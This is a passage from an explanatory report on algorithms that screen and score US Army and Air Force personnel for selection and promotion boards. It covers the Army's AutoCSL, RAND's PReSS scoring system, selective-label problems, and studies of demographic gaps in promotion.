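Suppose the algorithm had instead scored 30 officers too low across 15 branches. Each branch would have been two names short, well within normal year-to-year variation. This could happen to officers who had worked for civilian agencies or another service, whose raters may not write in the Army's usual style, or to officers who had spent years under one senior rater who writes plainly. No office checks the list on their behalf, and an officer who isn't invited can't tell whether the reason was a rater's wording or a weak record.

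Such errors are much easier to repair when a correct answer exists, as a 2026 Air Force mistake that involved no AI shows. The Air Force had marked a knowledge test for security forces airmen with an outdated scoring key. *‘Hard for everyone’* (Jowers, 2026) reports that a member of the promotions team discovered the error only after the results were out. The Air Force then re-marked all 2,285 candidates' tests. It found that 135 of the 586 people it had selected, or 23%, should not have been chosen, and it identified the 135 who should have been chosen instead.

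An error that changed nearly a quarter of the Air Force's selections went unnoticed until after publication, when one employee spotted it. The Air Force could then work out exactly whom it had wronged. The Army has no definitive reading of a senior rater's narrative to check against, so it can only ask people to read the reports again, and it first has to know whose reports to pick.

A falling number of overrides is weaker evidence of improvement than it appears, because the count covers only the mistakes that people found. It would fall if the algorithm got better, but also if branch staff came to trust the list and checked it less carefully.

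Reviewers could tell these apart by reading a random sample of the files that the algorithm rejected, without seeing its scores. If 2% of the rejected officers deserved an invitation, a sample of 150 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. Boards usually spend a few minutes on each file, so a small panel could read the sample in one or two days.

### The Army's case for the algorithm

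In the existing process, board members could hardly study each officer carefully. Timings from other boards suggest that they have only minutes for each file, and they get tired over several weeks. AutoCSL gives the same report the same score regardless of when it comes up. Because it learns from many reviewers, its scores also tend towards what a typical reviewer would have given, so an officer's result depends less on who happens to read the file.

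Saling and Malejko examined reports that the algorithm and a human reviewer had scored very differently. Sometimes the reviewer had missed something. In other cases, Saling said, "harsh reviewers" had pulled scores down and the algorithm's score was much fairer. These cases matter because an algorithm that merely copied each reviewer's mistakes could not have exposed those mistakes.

How much the correction matters depends on how a board divides its work. If every member scores every file, a member who is equally harsh to everyone lowers all the scores by the same amount and doesn't change the candidates' order. Harshness can change the order when members read different files, or when one member is harsh only to certain officers. A model that learns the average habits of reviewers will smooth out one member's dislike of an officer, but not a dislike that most reviewers share. The staff who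 judged the algorithm's score to be fairer were reviewing their own project's results, so a blind comparison would have been more convincing.

AutoCSL's consistency is also a weakness, because any error it makes affects every file that contains the same wording. Panel members from several backgrounds are less likely to all make the same mistake. A military intelligence colonel on the panel, for example, would have recognised strong intelligence reports at once.

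The Army's best argument is that the algorithm saves time. Malejko described it as the first stage of a "multiple hurdle" selection, in which a quick step removes people who are unlikely to compete and leaves more time to study the rest. This is a reasonable use of software if the first step removes only the clearly weak. However, AutoCSL issued about as many invitations as earlier boards, so it also had to decide close cases near the cut-off. The Army could have used a small part of the weeks it saved to have people read the files just below the cut-off.

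In 2025 the Army cancelled the assessment for which AutoCSL had chosen invitees, and went back to picking commanders from their files. At the assessment, candidates who had passed the screen were judged on new evidence. If the Army now uses an algorithm to screen candidates for a board that reads the same evaluation reports as the algorithm, the board has little new information with which to correct the algorithm's errors. That autumn, Rampy described an algorithm that screens officers for a command board, but did not say how the cancellation had affected its role.

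### The enlisted board pilot

At the same October 2025 meeting, the Army announced that it was piloting AI for the boards that evaluate noncommissioned officers, the sergeants who lead enlisted soldiers. Rampy explained, according to Task & Purpose, that these boards review thousands of records, including those of soldiers who are "not even competitive for promotion" but must still get a score for the order of merit list. The pilot is part of a wider reform of the Army's boards, intended in part to make them more transparent.

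The software checks whether soldiers meet requirements such as certain schooling or job experience, and it automatically scores their evaluation reports. A soldier can correct a missing course by producing the certificate, but would have trouble proving a low score for a narrative wrong, because the score estimates what a human would have thought. "Not competitive" can mean either that a soldier lacks a requirement or that a report scored low, so a rule that screens people out as "not competitive" needs to specify which one applies.

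Malejko, by then a colonel and the command's chief talent analytics officer, said that people could override the computer at every step. The Army had also added controls against bias. The software ignores branch and rank, and the team checks that the racial or ethnic associations of a soldier's name don't affect the scores. But branch can still affect scores even when it is left out of the inputs, as the military intelligence case shows.

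An enlisted soldier wrongly ranked at the bottom of the list can lose more than an invitation. Human Resources Command also uses the yearly order of merit list to decide whom to retain, according to the U.S. Army's *NCO evaluation changes create flexibility, boost readiness*. Soldiers who fail to make the fully qualified list can face involuntary separation. Rampy wants boards to spend less time on weak files. That makes sense for promotions, but weak files most need a careful human reader when the board is deciding who may have to leave the Army.

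The Army has released little about the pilot since. Nieves (2026), in *Army Human Resources continuous transformation*, an official article from March, mentions AI for routine personnel actions and inquiries but not for scoring board files. The U.S. Army's *MILPER Number* (2026), a notice to soldiers, scheduled an evaluation board for sergeants major at Fort Knox on August 12, 2026, and its published summary does not mention software. By late 2026 there was still no published count of how many enlisted soldiers the pilot had screened out, or how many of them human reviewers had restored.

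Malejko wants to apply the lessons to officer promotion boards, but the Army first needs authority from Congress. Personnel staff at Army headquarters still consider the safeguards unsettled. In *AI in Personnel Analytics and the Civilian Hiring Process*, an undated Air University research question, they ask what guardrails and oversight are needed when algorithms influence "career-altering decisions".

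### Research in South Korea

No armed force outside the United States appears to have published comparable figures for a screening algorithm in use. The closest public research comes from South Korea, where *Military Officer Promotion Prediction Model Using Bayesian Network* (Jang and Jung, 2024) presents a model that predicts officer promotions. Jang works at the Korea National Defense University and Jung on the personnel staff of the air force headquarters. A Bayesian network represents each factor, such as a rating or a type of experience, as a point in a diagram and calculates how the probability of promotion changes with it.

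Jang and Jung's purpose differs from AutoCSL's. Selection systems commonly give each factor a set number of points to reflect its importance, and Jang and Jung argue that checking whether promotion results reflect those factors matters as much as scoring them fairly. Past board decisions are the right label for that question because researchers can use a model that imitates a board to learn what the board rewards.

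A larger project at ETRI, a South Korean research institute, set out to build a platform that would follow conscripts and other service members from enlistment to discharge. The project, funded by the science ministry, planned for the platform to recommend specialties and postings based on aptitude and experience, and to monitor fitness, injuries and psychological state to prevent accidents. Combining these purposes could give soldiers a reason to hide problems, because they may suspect that an honest answer about stress might affect their posting.

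### The US Air Force's experiment

On May 8, 2026, the US Air Force disclosed its own experiment with using AI to screen and rank candidates for promotion boards (Military Times, 2026). It is one of the projects of an "AI Action Team" that David Wolfe, the service's senior enlisted leader, discussed that day at a forum of the Military Officers Association of America. Wolfe began assembling the team in December 2025, and it had grown from about 30 people to about 100.

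Explaining why the Air Force wants help, Wolfe said, "We don't really do talent management in the Air Force; we do replacement management," meaning that the service fills vacancies without always finding the right person. Wolfe also said that the Air Force was "not letting AI pick" officers. The software would automate work in the background so that board members could see and judge a record more easily.

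Board members have so little time for each record that preparing a file is close to judging it. If software decides which facts appear at the top of the screen, members will probably give those facts most of their attention. If it also sorts the candidates, members see a ranking before they form their own opinion. Whether AI picks officers depends on such details, which the Air Force has not made public.

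In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CMSAF*, Wolfe describes experiments that look at how the service has run promotion boards and chosen people for awards, so they seem to draw on past decisions. The risk is small if the team uses those decisions only to find slow steps in the process, but if it uses them as training labels, the software will learn to reproduce the decisions of earlier boards.

People have already begun to adapt to software whose workings they don't know. *The Air Force is Testing AI for Promotion Boards*, a MyBaseGuide article by retired Air Force colonel Mickey Addison, noted that the service's personnel center had issued no formal statement about the experiment. It advised airmen to make sure their records were complete and to write performance statements in standard military terms that an automated system can easily parse. Complete records help everyone, and plain writing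 is welcome, but if the software rewards standard terms, airmen whose supervisors have heard this advice will gain over equally good airmen whose supervisors haven't.

In August 2026 Wolfe announced several changes to enlisted promotion and an AI agent to help airmen understand policies and career options. The U.S. Air Force's *CMSAF announces EPME Modernization, additional enlisted force initiatives at AFSA Summit*, the official account of the speech, does not mention the board experiment. Over four years, 59 senior master sergeants had declined promotion to chief master sergeant, the highest enlisted grade. Under one of the changes, which starts with the 2026 cycle, the Air Force will offer such a vacancy to the next qualified person on the board's order of merit. A difference of one place just below the cut-off can now decide a promotion, which it could not do before.

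## RAND's system for scoring Air Force performance reports

The Air Force has not explained how the software in its 2026 promotion experiment works, but RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US military, has published a method for a similar task. RAND's Personnel Records Scoring System (PReSS) uses the text of Air Force performance reports to predict boards' decisions about the people they describe.

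RAND first tried the idea in a smaller project, which Schulker, Lim and colleagues describe in *Can Artificial Intelligence Help Improve Air Force Talent Management?* (2021). They needed a large sample of performance narratives, with labels showing which ones described the best performers. Digitising old reports took a lot of tuning and computing time.

Schulker, Williams and colleagues (2024) used board results as labels for PReSS in *The Personnel Records Scoring System*. They predicted promotions to lieutenant colonel and colonel, and scores from the Developmental Education Designation Board, which considers officers for further military schooling.

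### How the text becomes a score

The program breaks each report into terms (single words or short phrases) and records which terms appear in each officer's file. It represents each career as a long row of ones and zeros, which discards most of the grammar and word order. The column for "squadron commander", for example, holds a 1 if that phrase appears in the file and a 0 if it doesn't.

A linear model then gives each term a weight. A term gets a positive weight if officers whose files contained it did better with boards than officers with otherwise similar files.

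In a hypothetical example, two majors each led a maintenance team of 40 people and cut repair time by a fifth. The first major's rater ended the report with "send to senior school", a phrase promotion boards recognize. The second major's rater meant the same thing but wrote "would benefit from further study", which is too rare in old reports to have a weight.

| Term | Invented weight | First major | Second major |
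|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| "led" | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| "cut repair time" | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| "send to senior school" | +1.3 | +1.3 | 0 |
| Total | | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| Predicted chance of promotion | | 73% | 43% |

The logistic formula turns the totals into probabilities. One phrase raises the predicted chance by 30 percentage points, although the two majors did the same work.

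Both predictions may be accurate if boards read a missing phrase as a lukewarm endorsement, as they could a missing ranking. The model can't distinguish a second rater who was lukewarm from one who didn't know the custom, and often the board can't either.

Schulker and colleagues found that expert raters would recognise the words and phrases their models relied on. This is partly reassuring, because a model can also reach high accuracy by using coincidences in the data, such as the name of a base where several successful officers happened to serve. But it also suggests the models had learned the coded language of raters and boards.

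### Why simple models did about as well as deep learning

The RAND team found that its linear models predicted about as well as deep learning models, which are neural networks with many layers. The team attributes the simple models' high accuracy, which took little tuning, to the constrained language of the reports.

A deep network's main advantage is that it can use context, so it might work out that "would benefit from further study" resembles "send to senior school". That ability adds little when nearly every rater uses the same stock phrases. There is also a limit to how well any model can predict board decisions, because a decision near the cut-off may depend on who sat on the board that year, which can't be learned from the text.

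A linear model is easier to inspect because an analyst can list the weights and look for ones that make no sense. The same list would also help anyone who wanted to game the system.

The comparison used the older officer performance reports. The Air Force moved to plain narrative statements in 2022, which gave raters less reason to use the old stock phrases. A model that depends on exact terms may therefore lose some accuracy, and deep learning could then have a larger advantage.

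### How closely a model can copy a board

*Deep Neural Networks* (Newton and Masaitis, 2023) describes an Air Force experiment that achieved high accuracy in imitating a board that chooses candidates for squadron command in Air Force Special Operations Command. The board's roughly 15 colonels and generals score every file from 6 to 10, discuss a file if two members' scores differ by two points or more, and average the scores.

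Newton and Masaitis used 75 columns of career data on 332 flying officers, but not the text of the reports. They trained a neural network on 249 of the officers and tested it on the other 83. Its scores differed from the board's by 0.145 points on average and 0.666 points at most.

The board had put 160 of the 332 officers on its list. The network agreed with the board on 78 of the 83 test officers, or 94%. Always guessing the more common result would have been right for 52% of them, so this is strong evidence that the network successfully imitated the board. Because there were so few test officers, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 98%.

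In all five errors, the network left out an officer whom the board had chosen. The network's full list also had 160 names, so it must have included at least five officers from the training group whom the board had turned down.

The authors avoided using the text partly because guidelines for rankings such as "#1/XX Majors" change from year to year. They argue that the network could work without these rankings because other entries, such as early promotion, contain much of the same information.

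### The October 2025 update

In RAND's update, *Improving the Personnel Records Scoring System for Air Force Active-Duty Officers*, Hyde, Lim and colleagues (2025) extended PReSS to senior enlisted airmen. They also found that the information in the report text and the personnel database overlaps. Either alone could predict careers, but the best models used both. They recommend the combined version, called Model 3.

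Hyde and colleagues describe the accuracy as high, and better than the first version's on stricter measures. As with AutoCSL, stricter measures matter because a program can reach high plain accuracy by predicting the most common result for everyone.

The team also found that some features are associated with promotion throughout a career, while the importance of others changes with seniority. A single set of weights for all ranks would hide these differences.

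The update recommends using PReSS for senior enlisted airmen and for officers from major to colonel. It says the Air Force already has the key data needed to do so. It also suggests exploring extensions such as automated feedback to airmen and officers.

Hyde and colleagues say the tool measures whether people have "fulfilled the expectations" for milestones such as promotion. This overstates what the label measures, since some officers miss promotion only because there are too few vacancies.

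### A perfect copy keeps the mistakes

If PReSS predicted every board decision correctly, it would also predict every mistaken decision.

Special operations officers' scores from the board were linked to their commissioning source and aircraft community, and the network's scores showed the same links. Newton and Masaitis note that an officer's commissioning source and aircraft community don't necessarily indicate how well the officer performs, and that their method "does not remove bias from the board".

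Researchers can check whether a board is missing something by using a measure the board didn't produce. In *Using Natural Language Processing to Increase Prediction and Reduce Subgroup Differences*, Campion, Campion and colleagues did this with 1,828 applications for Air Force officer training. Their software counted how many different kinds of content appeared in each part of an application, such as the applicant's achievements or letters of reference, so repeating a point did not raise the count. The team tested how well these counts predicted the board's scores and the applicants' later results in training.

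Together, the software's and the board's scores explained, on average, about 6.5 percentage points more of the variation in training performance than the board's scores alone. This may underestimate the gain, because the team kept only the parts of the application that also correlated with board scores.

What pleased the board was not always what went with good training results. These correlations are for applicants to flying jobs:

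| What the software measured | Correlation with the board's score | Correlation with training test results |
|---|---|---|
| Career achievements | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Letters of reference | 0.17 | −0.09 |
| Having held a supervisory job | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Interviewer's comments | 0.08 | 0.29 |

A model trained to copy the board would give letters of reference more weight than interviewers' comments, while one trained on test results would probably do the opposite.

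Some of the contrast probably arises because the Air Force used separate panels to score serving airmen and civilians, while the table combines the two groups. Interviewers' comments varied far more in the airmen's files than in the civilians', and letters varied less. If airmen also did better in training because they already knew the Air Force, the comments would look more useful than they were. Still, training results, even from a course of nine to 17 weeks, are a much better test of a board than how well software can imitate it.

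### The people whose results nobody sees

Campion and colleagues had training results for only 300 of the 497 applicants to flying jobs, a problem known as selective labels. PReSS avoids this problem when it predicts boards' decisions, because every officer a board considers gets a decision. But the problem does arise when someone tries to check whether those decisions were right.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) expresses the difference in two formulas. For promotion, X is the contents of an officer's file, Y = 1 means that the officer does well in the higher grade, and D = 1 means that the board promoted the officer. The Air Force wants to know P(Y = 1 | X), the chance that an officer with this file would do well, but its data can directly show only P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the chance that an officer with this file does well if a board also promoted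 them.

The two can point in opposite directions. Suppose 100 majors meet a board, and 60 have a familiar phrase of praise in their reports. The board promotes 50 of those 60 but only 10 of the other 40. It picks these 10 because of something the model has no data on, perhaps an outstanding combat record that isn't in the personnel database.

| | Promoted | Did well after promotion | Would have done well if all had been promoted |
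|---|---|---|---|
| With the phrase | 50 of 60 | 35 of 50 (70%) | 39 of 60 (65%) |
| Without the phrase | 10 of 40 | 8 of 10 (80%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |

Officers without the phrase do worse as a group, but the board promoted only the exceptional ones, so a model trained on results after promotion would predict that officers without the phrase do better. The last column is visible only because the example is invented. A similar effect could help explain why letters of reference had a slightly negative correlation with training results, since applicants with weak letters needed other strengths to get in.

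Courts and medicine have the same difficulty. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that judges see whether a defendant returns to court only if they release the defendant. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) connects the problem to verification bias in medical research, which arises when only some patients get the test that would confirm or rule out a diagnosis.

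Later promotions to colonel are a weak test of whether a board chose the right majors for lieutenant colonel, because the majors it passed over never got the chance to compete for colonel. The board that selects colonels also reads many of the same reports, so it may repeat the earlier board's mistakes.

Selection can also cause later success. An officer sent to a sought-after school may learn more, meet influential people and get a better next job. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) calls this an intervention effect and notes that we can see a person's outcome only under the decision that was made. Nobody can see how the same officer would have done without the school. In the special operations data, officers promoted early tended to get higher command scores. Both boards may have recognised talent, or the earlier board's choice may have influenced the later one.

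Researchers can recover some of the missing information by comparing decision-makers. If a lenient panel promotes officers whom a strict panel would reject, their later performance provides evidence about officers near the cut-off. Chen, Li and Mao (2023) develop this approach in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, but they warn that determining a model's true error rate this way requires overly strong assumptions. In promotions, files would have to reach the panels more or less at random, and the choice of panel would have to affect later performance only through the promotion itself. Even then, researchers would learn nothing about officers whom every panel rejects.

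When experts consistently agree, another method uses their decision in place of the missing outcome. In the simulations in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), this method worked best in every case except its known failure mode. It makes sense when agreement comes from expertise, but senior officers may also agree because they had similar careers and learned the same habits. In that case, the method would put their shared prejudice into the training data.

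Better labels would help more than more sophisticated statistics. *Machine Learning-Enabled Recommendations for the Air Force Officer Assignment System* (Calkins, Graham and colleagues, 2024) recommends collecting data on how satisfied position owners are with the officers they received. These ratings would still be opinions and would cover only officers who got the job. But they would assess work already done, and position owners would have less reason to inflate them if the ratings stayed out of promotion files. The Air Force could also fill a few school places by lottery from officers close to the cut-off, to learn how the people it usually turns down would do.

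### What a consistent benchmark can expose

Hyde and colleagues at RAND have a good reply to the criticism that PReSS only repeats the past. They want to use it as a benchmark for checking the decisions of raters and of developmental teams, the groups that guide officers' careers. Like AutoCSL, PReSS gives the same result for the same file every time, so comparing human decisions with its results makes an unusual run of decisions easier to spot.

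Suppose the model gives each of 200 officers a 90% chance of selection, and its estimates have been reliable in the past. About 20 of the officers should still be rejected. If a new board rejects 40, something has changed, and the Air Force should find out what. A single surprising rejection would be weak evidence of a change.

A board that departs from the benchmark may have been careless, or it may have had a good reason. If the Air Force told members to give more credit for technical skill and they did, a benchmark trained on earlier boards would show their scores as errors. Calling such a benchmark "objective" is therefore misleading, because it mostly reflects past boards' opinions. It can show that a board departed from the usual standard, but not that the standard itself is flawed.

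The benchmark also needs fresh human scores. Newton and Masaitis suggest that members keep scoring 10% to 20% of candidates by hand. For their 332 officers, that would be 33 to 66 files, enough to notice a large general shift. But the AC-130 gunship community had only 73 eligible officers, so a 10% sample would include about seven of them, too few to detect a modest error limited to that group.

### Summaries instead of rankings

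PReSS can also produce a report on each person that highlights the most significant statements in their record, including those that count against them. *Leveraging Machine Learning to Improve Human Resource Management* (Schulker, Walsh and colleagues, 2024) advises the Air Force to develop automatic summaries first. It recommends gradually giving the software more influence or using it for higher-stakes decisions, after tests show that it is accurate, fair and explainable.

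This advice is sensible because a board member can disagree that a highlighted sentence is important, but has little basis for disputing a score of 0.43. A wrong highlight in a career counselling session also does less harm than a wrong rank shown to a promotion board.

The danger is that the same weights may decide what the summary includes. In the invented example, the first major's summary would include "send to senior school", while the second major's would have no strong endorsement. A summary could also omit an unusual achievement, because terms that rarely appeared in old reports have little or no weight.

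The Air Force could test how summaries affect scores before using them in a real selection. It could give one group of experienced officers the full files and another group the same files with summaries on top, then compare the scores. If the summaries move many people across the cut-off, they are riskier than their modest purpose suggests.

### Would feedback help officers or teach raters to game the model?

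One argument for automated feedback is fairness. Some officers have mentors who have sat on boards and can explain what boards look for, while others have to guess. A tool that told everyone which jobs and qualifications mattered at each stage would narrow that gap, and people could also use it to find missing records.

Raters already get advice on what boards like. The Air Force Reserve Command's *RIO AFRC Writing Guide* (2014), for example, offered to help raters "write strong reports to build promotable records". PReSS could make such advice much more precise by attaching a number to each phrase.

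Suppose 30 of 100 majors are outstanding, and raters use a certain phrase for 24 of those 30 and for six of the other majors. The phrase is a useful signal because four in five officers who receive it are outstanding. After the feedback arrives, raters use it for all 30 outstanding officers and for 50 of the others. The share who are outstanding falls to three in eight, but the phrase has the same weight in the model. Retraining on new board decisions may lower that weight if boards have noticed the overuse, but raters can then start overusing another phrase.

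Advice about experience is harder to exploit with words alone, but it can still mislead. Special operations officers who completed their professional education by correspondence tended to get lower board scores. Telling an officer to attend in person is useful only if a place is available, and it improves the officer's work only if the classroom teaches something the correspondence course doesn't. If boards simply prefer in-person attendance, officers could spend months away from their units just to get a better score.

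The Air Force should therefore start with feedback on missing records and on experience clearly linked to the next job. It should keep phrase weights out of the feedback, but it can't rely on secrecy, because experienced raters already recognise the important phrases. A better safeguard is to reduce the phrases' effect on the score. To measure that effect, developers could ask experienced raters to reword a few hundred reports, keeping the facts and the strength of the praise the same, and score both versions. If the scores often change by as much as the 30 percentage points in the invented example, the model is rewarding knowledge of the code and shouldn't yet be used for career advice.

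## Bias by group, branch and career path in past promotion decisions

A model trained on past promotions also learns any differences in how often boards promoted men and women, people of different races, or officers from different career fields. Researchers have measured such differences in the US Navy and Army but found them much harder to explain than to measure, even with hundreds of facts about each officer.

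### Who becomes a commander in the Navy

The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit research organisation that works for the Pentagon, studied promotion to commander, the Navy's equivalent of lieutenant colonel. Its paper, *Explaining Differences in Predicted O-5 Promotion Outcomes by Race/Ethnicity and Sex* (Lockwood, King and Augustine, 2020), used records of 45,006 line officers who joined between 2001 and 2018. This group excludes staff professions such as medicine. The 306 items of data included specialties, units, qualifications and number of dependants, but not evaluation reports.

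Only those who joined in 2001–2004 had served long enough for the promotion results to be clear:

| Group | Number who joined | Served at least 14 years | Became commander | Became commander, among those who served 14 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 7,691 | 31.7% | 22.5% | 70.9% |
| Black men | 519 | 30.8% | 19.5% | 63.1% |
| Hispanic men | 574 | 33.4% | 20.9% | 62.5% |
| Other men | 371 | 31.0% | 19.7% | 63.5% |
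| White women | 1,242 | 15.1% | 13.1% | 87.2% |
| Other women | 313 | 21.1% | 15.7% | 74.2% |

Overall, 22.1% of the men and 13.6% of the women became commanders. Women fell behind because more of them left. Among those who served 14 years, women were promoted at a higher rate than men. If women had stayed at the same rate as men and their promotion rate had not changed, about 27% of them would have become commanders. That estimate is probably too high, because the women who stayed may have been those with the best prospects.

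Among men who served 14 years, the promotion rate for minority officers was seven or eight percentage points lower than for White officers. But only 160 Black men served that long, and about a dozen more promotions would have closed their gap. In a year-by-year plot of promotions that removed officers who left and allowed for those who might still be promoted, the differences between groups were not statistically distinguishable.

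Lockwood and colleagues then trained a model made of many decision trees to predict promotion, leaving out race and sex. They used SHAP to measure how far each item in an officer's record moved that officer's prediction above or below the average. In principle, SHAP compares the prediction with and without the item for every order in which the items could be added, then averages the differences. They compared the average size of these effects across groups.

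The officer's subspecialty, usually a field of postgraduate study, was the most important item for promotion in every group. It mattered more for women and minorities than for White men. About half of the 23 broad subspecialties consisted almost entirely of White men.

Some of these effects are smaller than they look. Oceanography multiplied a Black man's odds of promotion by 1.96 on average, and a White man's by 1.72. Odds are the chance of promotion divided by the chance of no promotion, so these multipliers raise a 30% chance to about 46% for a Black man and about 42% for a White man. Lockwood and colleagues got 59% for a Black man because they multiplied the 30% chance itself by 1.96.

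*Identifying Correlates of Navy Line Officer Retention and Promotion* (Lockwood, Augustine and King, 2021) ranks the items by influence but does not calculate how much of any gap they explain, or how much remains. This would be difficult because, as the paper points out, items that correlate with race or sex will absorb their effects. If boards had been prejudiced against women, part of that prejudice could have appeared in the model as the effect of a subspecialty where many women work. The team also didn't test the model on officers outside the data used to fit it, because they wanted the closest fit to the existing data. They rightly treat the results as hypotheses to investigate.

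### Staying longer and rising less in the Army

RAND found a different pattern in the Army. Lytell, Hansen and colleagues (2023), in *Striving for Diversity*, examined officers' records from October 2001 to January 2022. Minority captains were more likely than White captains to stay until they could compete for major, but less likely to be promoted at each later step:

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian American and Pacific Islander |
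|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captains who stayed until eligible | 48.7% | 63.7% | 58.2% | 52.1% |
| Promoted to major | 90.9% | 85.8% | 87.6% | 88.4% |
| Promoted to lieutenant colonel | 89.2% | 80.7% | 83.3% | 86.1% |
| Promoted to colonel | 63.5% | 53.2% | 49.6% | 54.6% |

The gaps in early promotion were larger. Hispanic officers were 45% less likely than White officers to be promoted to major early, and Black officers were 39% less likely. Accounting for differences in gender, age, dependants and occupation narrowed some of the gaps in promotion rates but generally did not eliminate them.

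Multiplying the promotion rates by the share of officers who stayed at each grade gives a captain's overall chance of becoming a colonel, which is 11.9% for White captains, 11.7% for Black captains and 10.5% for Hispanic captains. Black captains' higher retention nearly offsets their lower promotion rates, so a developer who used "became a colonel" as the label would see almost no gap between Black and White captains. A developer who used "promoted when considered" would see a gap at every board.

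### One gap, several possible causes

If boards promote 80% of one group and 70% of another, the rates alone don't show why. Raters may have marked the second group lower for the same work, commanders may have given its members fewer of the jobs that boards reward, or more of its members may have chosen fields with fewer senior posts.

There is some evidence of bias by group, branch and career path. In *Retention of Racial-Ethnic Minorities in the Regular Army* (2023), Lytell and colleagues report that senior raters' opinions weigh heavily in promotion, although it isn't always clear how a particular rater judges potential. Some of their interviewees suggested that combat branches, which are disproportionately White, offer more chances to advance. In *Improving Demographic Diversity in the U.S. Air Force Officer Corps* (2014), Lim, Mariano and colleagues report that flying careers have the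 highest promotion rates in the Air Force. It is often hard to tell from a database whether an officer chose a field freely.

Lim and colleagues compared women and minority Air Force officers with White men who had matching records, and promotion results did not differ in 93% of the comparisons. This is good evidence that promotion boards treated similar files alike, but it can't show that the files were fair, because an officer with a harsh rater may have had to do better work to earn the same record.

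A model trained on these decisions will tend to give the second group lower scores whatever the cause, because it is trained to reproduce the 80% and 70% rates, but the remedy depends on the cause. If ratings are biased, the remedy is better raters or a different training label. If postings are unequal, changes are needed years before the board meets. If people freely chose different careers, there may be nothing to fix. Unequal postings are the most awkward case for a model, because a low score could be accurate and still pass on an earlier unfairness. For example, an officer who never got to command a company may really be less ready to command a battalion.

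### Removing photographs and names

In July 2020 Defense Secretary Mark Esper ordered the services to stop showing photographs to selection boards. The Air Force had already stopped in 1999. The Navy had twice removed photographs and then brought them back. It said it restored them the second time because boards overwhelmingly found them useful (Navy, 2018).

IDA then assessed whether the services should also hide names and pronouns. *Assessing the Impact of Removing Demographic Indicators from Military Selection Boards* (Eliezer, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) describes an Army experiment in which mock board members scored several hundred files with and without photographs. They rated candidates of their own race slightly higher, but only when they could see the photograph.

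Eliezer and colleagues used about 1.3 million promotion records from the Army, Navy and Air Force to test whether removing photographs, or in the Air Force's case a code for minority status, affected minority officers' promotion rates in real boards. They compared the change in minority officers' rates after the removal with the change for White officers. If the minority rate rose by four points and the White rate by two, the estimated effect would be two points. They found no reliable effect on minority officers in any service. An apparent gain for Army women disappeared when the researchers changed their assumption about the underlying trend.

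Lytell's team at RAND reached a more hopeful conclusion. White captains had been promoted to major about 3% more often than others, and after the change the gap "pretty much went to zero", Lytell told Nieberg (2023), in *Minority officers stay in the Army longer but receive fewer promotions*. Both findings can be right. Eliezer and colleagues had one year of Army results after the change and combined all grades, so they could have missed an improvement limited to promotions to major. RAND had two years of results and looked at grades separately, but gaps can also shrink when a board has more places to fill. It is still unclear whether photographs held back minority captains.

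Hiding identity can also work against minorities. In 2021 the Navy's personnel chief, Vice Admiral John Nowell, said that diversity had fallen after the photographs were removed, and suggested reinstating them, according to Coffee or Die (2021). Three studies of civilian hiring in Europe and Australia likewise found that minority applicants did worse when employers couldn't identify them, probably because some employers had been trying to help them.

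Names would be much harder to remove than photographs. The Navy needed 99 minutes to redact a single file, and the Marine Corps estimated that redaction would cost $57.5 million over five years. Even with names removed, board members could guess that a senior infantry officer was a man, because combat jobs used to be closed to women. They might also recognise a colleague from a list of postings. IDA advised against removing names and recommended work on evaluations and career opportunities instead. That is sensible, because raters know the people they rate, and hiding names from the board wouldn't remove any bias already in the evaluations.

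The Marine Corps' *Requirement Update on Official Photographs for Non-Promotion Selection Boards* restored access to photographs for command, education, training and assignment boards, starting April 1, 2026. The service cites discipline, fitness and professional appearance. The law still keeps photographs out of promotion boards, but a photograph can influence promotion indirectly if it helps a Marine win a command that the next promotion board sees.

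### What a model can still detect

*Advancing Equitable Decisionmaking for the Department of Defense* (Cabreros, Snoke and colleagues, 2023) explains that "fairness through unawareness", deleting traits such as race, sex and branch from a model's inputs, often fails because other inputs are linked to those traits. A degree from a historically Black university, for instance, is strongly linked to race. Amazon's experimental recruiting model inferred sex from phrases such as "women's rugby team", and the Army's algorithm left out military intelligence officers even though branch was not one of its inputs.

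A model can repeat past bias against women without working out which candidates are women. If boards promoted fewer people who had held a certain staff job, a model trained on those decisions gives that job a negative weight. If women held the job more often than men, the model lowers women's scores more often.

Developers can go further and adjust each remaining input until it no longer correlates with race or sex. A tool that Cabreros and colleagues built does this one input at a time, which can miss combinations of inputs that together reveal race or sex. Suppose half the men and half the women in a unit are pilots, and half the men and half the women have served at a certain base. Neither fact alone indicates a person's sex. But if all the male pilots served at the base and none of the female pilots did, the two facts together identify every pilot's sex.

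Removing every clue to a soldier's sex from the record would also remove useful information. Infantry experience is one such clue, but a board choosing an infantry commander needs to know about it.

### The AI Scholars

An unusual career can also hurt an officer's chances of promotion. The Army's Artificial Intelligence Scholars programme sends about twenty officers a year to graduate school for two years, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, and then to the Army's AI centre for two more. Captain Nathaniel Fairbank, a graduate of the programme, wrote for the Modern War Institute that only four of the first seven scholars to compete for on-time promotion to major succeeded, compared with more than 80% of captains normally.

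Fairbank blames the timetable and the rating pool. A captain has about four and a half years before the board meets, but needs at least five and a half: four for the programme, six months for military schooling, and at least a year in the company-level job that boards expect. The scholars also have no rated reports from graduate school, and at the AI centre they compete with one another for a limited number of top-block ratings. Most other Army scholarship programmes take officers after these career steps and then assign them to different units.

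Seven officers are too few to prove the point. If each had an 80% chance, four or fewer would succeed about 15% of the time, so Fairbank goes too far in ruling out chance. The timetable is stronger evidence because its arithmetic doesn't depend on how these seven performed. The board's view also deserves consideration, because an infantry major will lead soldiers, and someone who has spent four years on software may have had less practice leading them.

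A model trained on past promotions would probably score the scholars low too. Their files have few top blocks, a gap in the reports and no company command, all of which usually go with failure to be promoted. Labeling the scholars in the training data would hardly help, because there are only seven results to learn from. The Army's logistics branch now counts data-engineering and data-analysis jobs as the key experience officers need, but a model trained on earlier logistics boards would still treat them as time away from the normal career path.

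### When fair rules conflict

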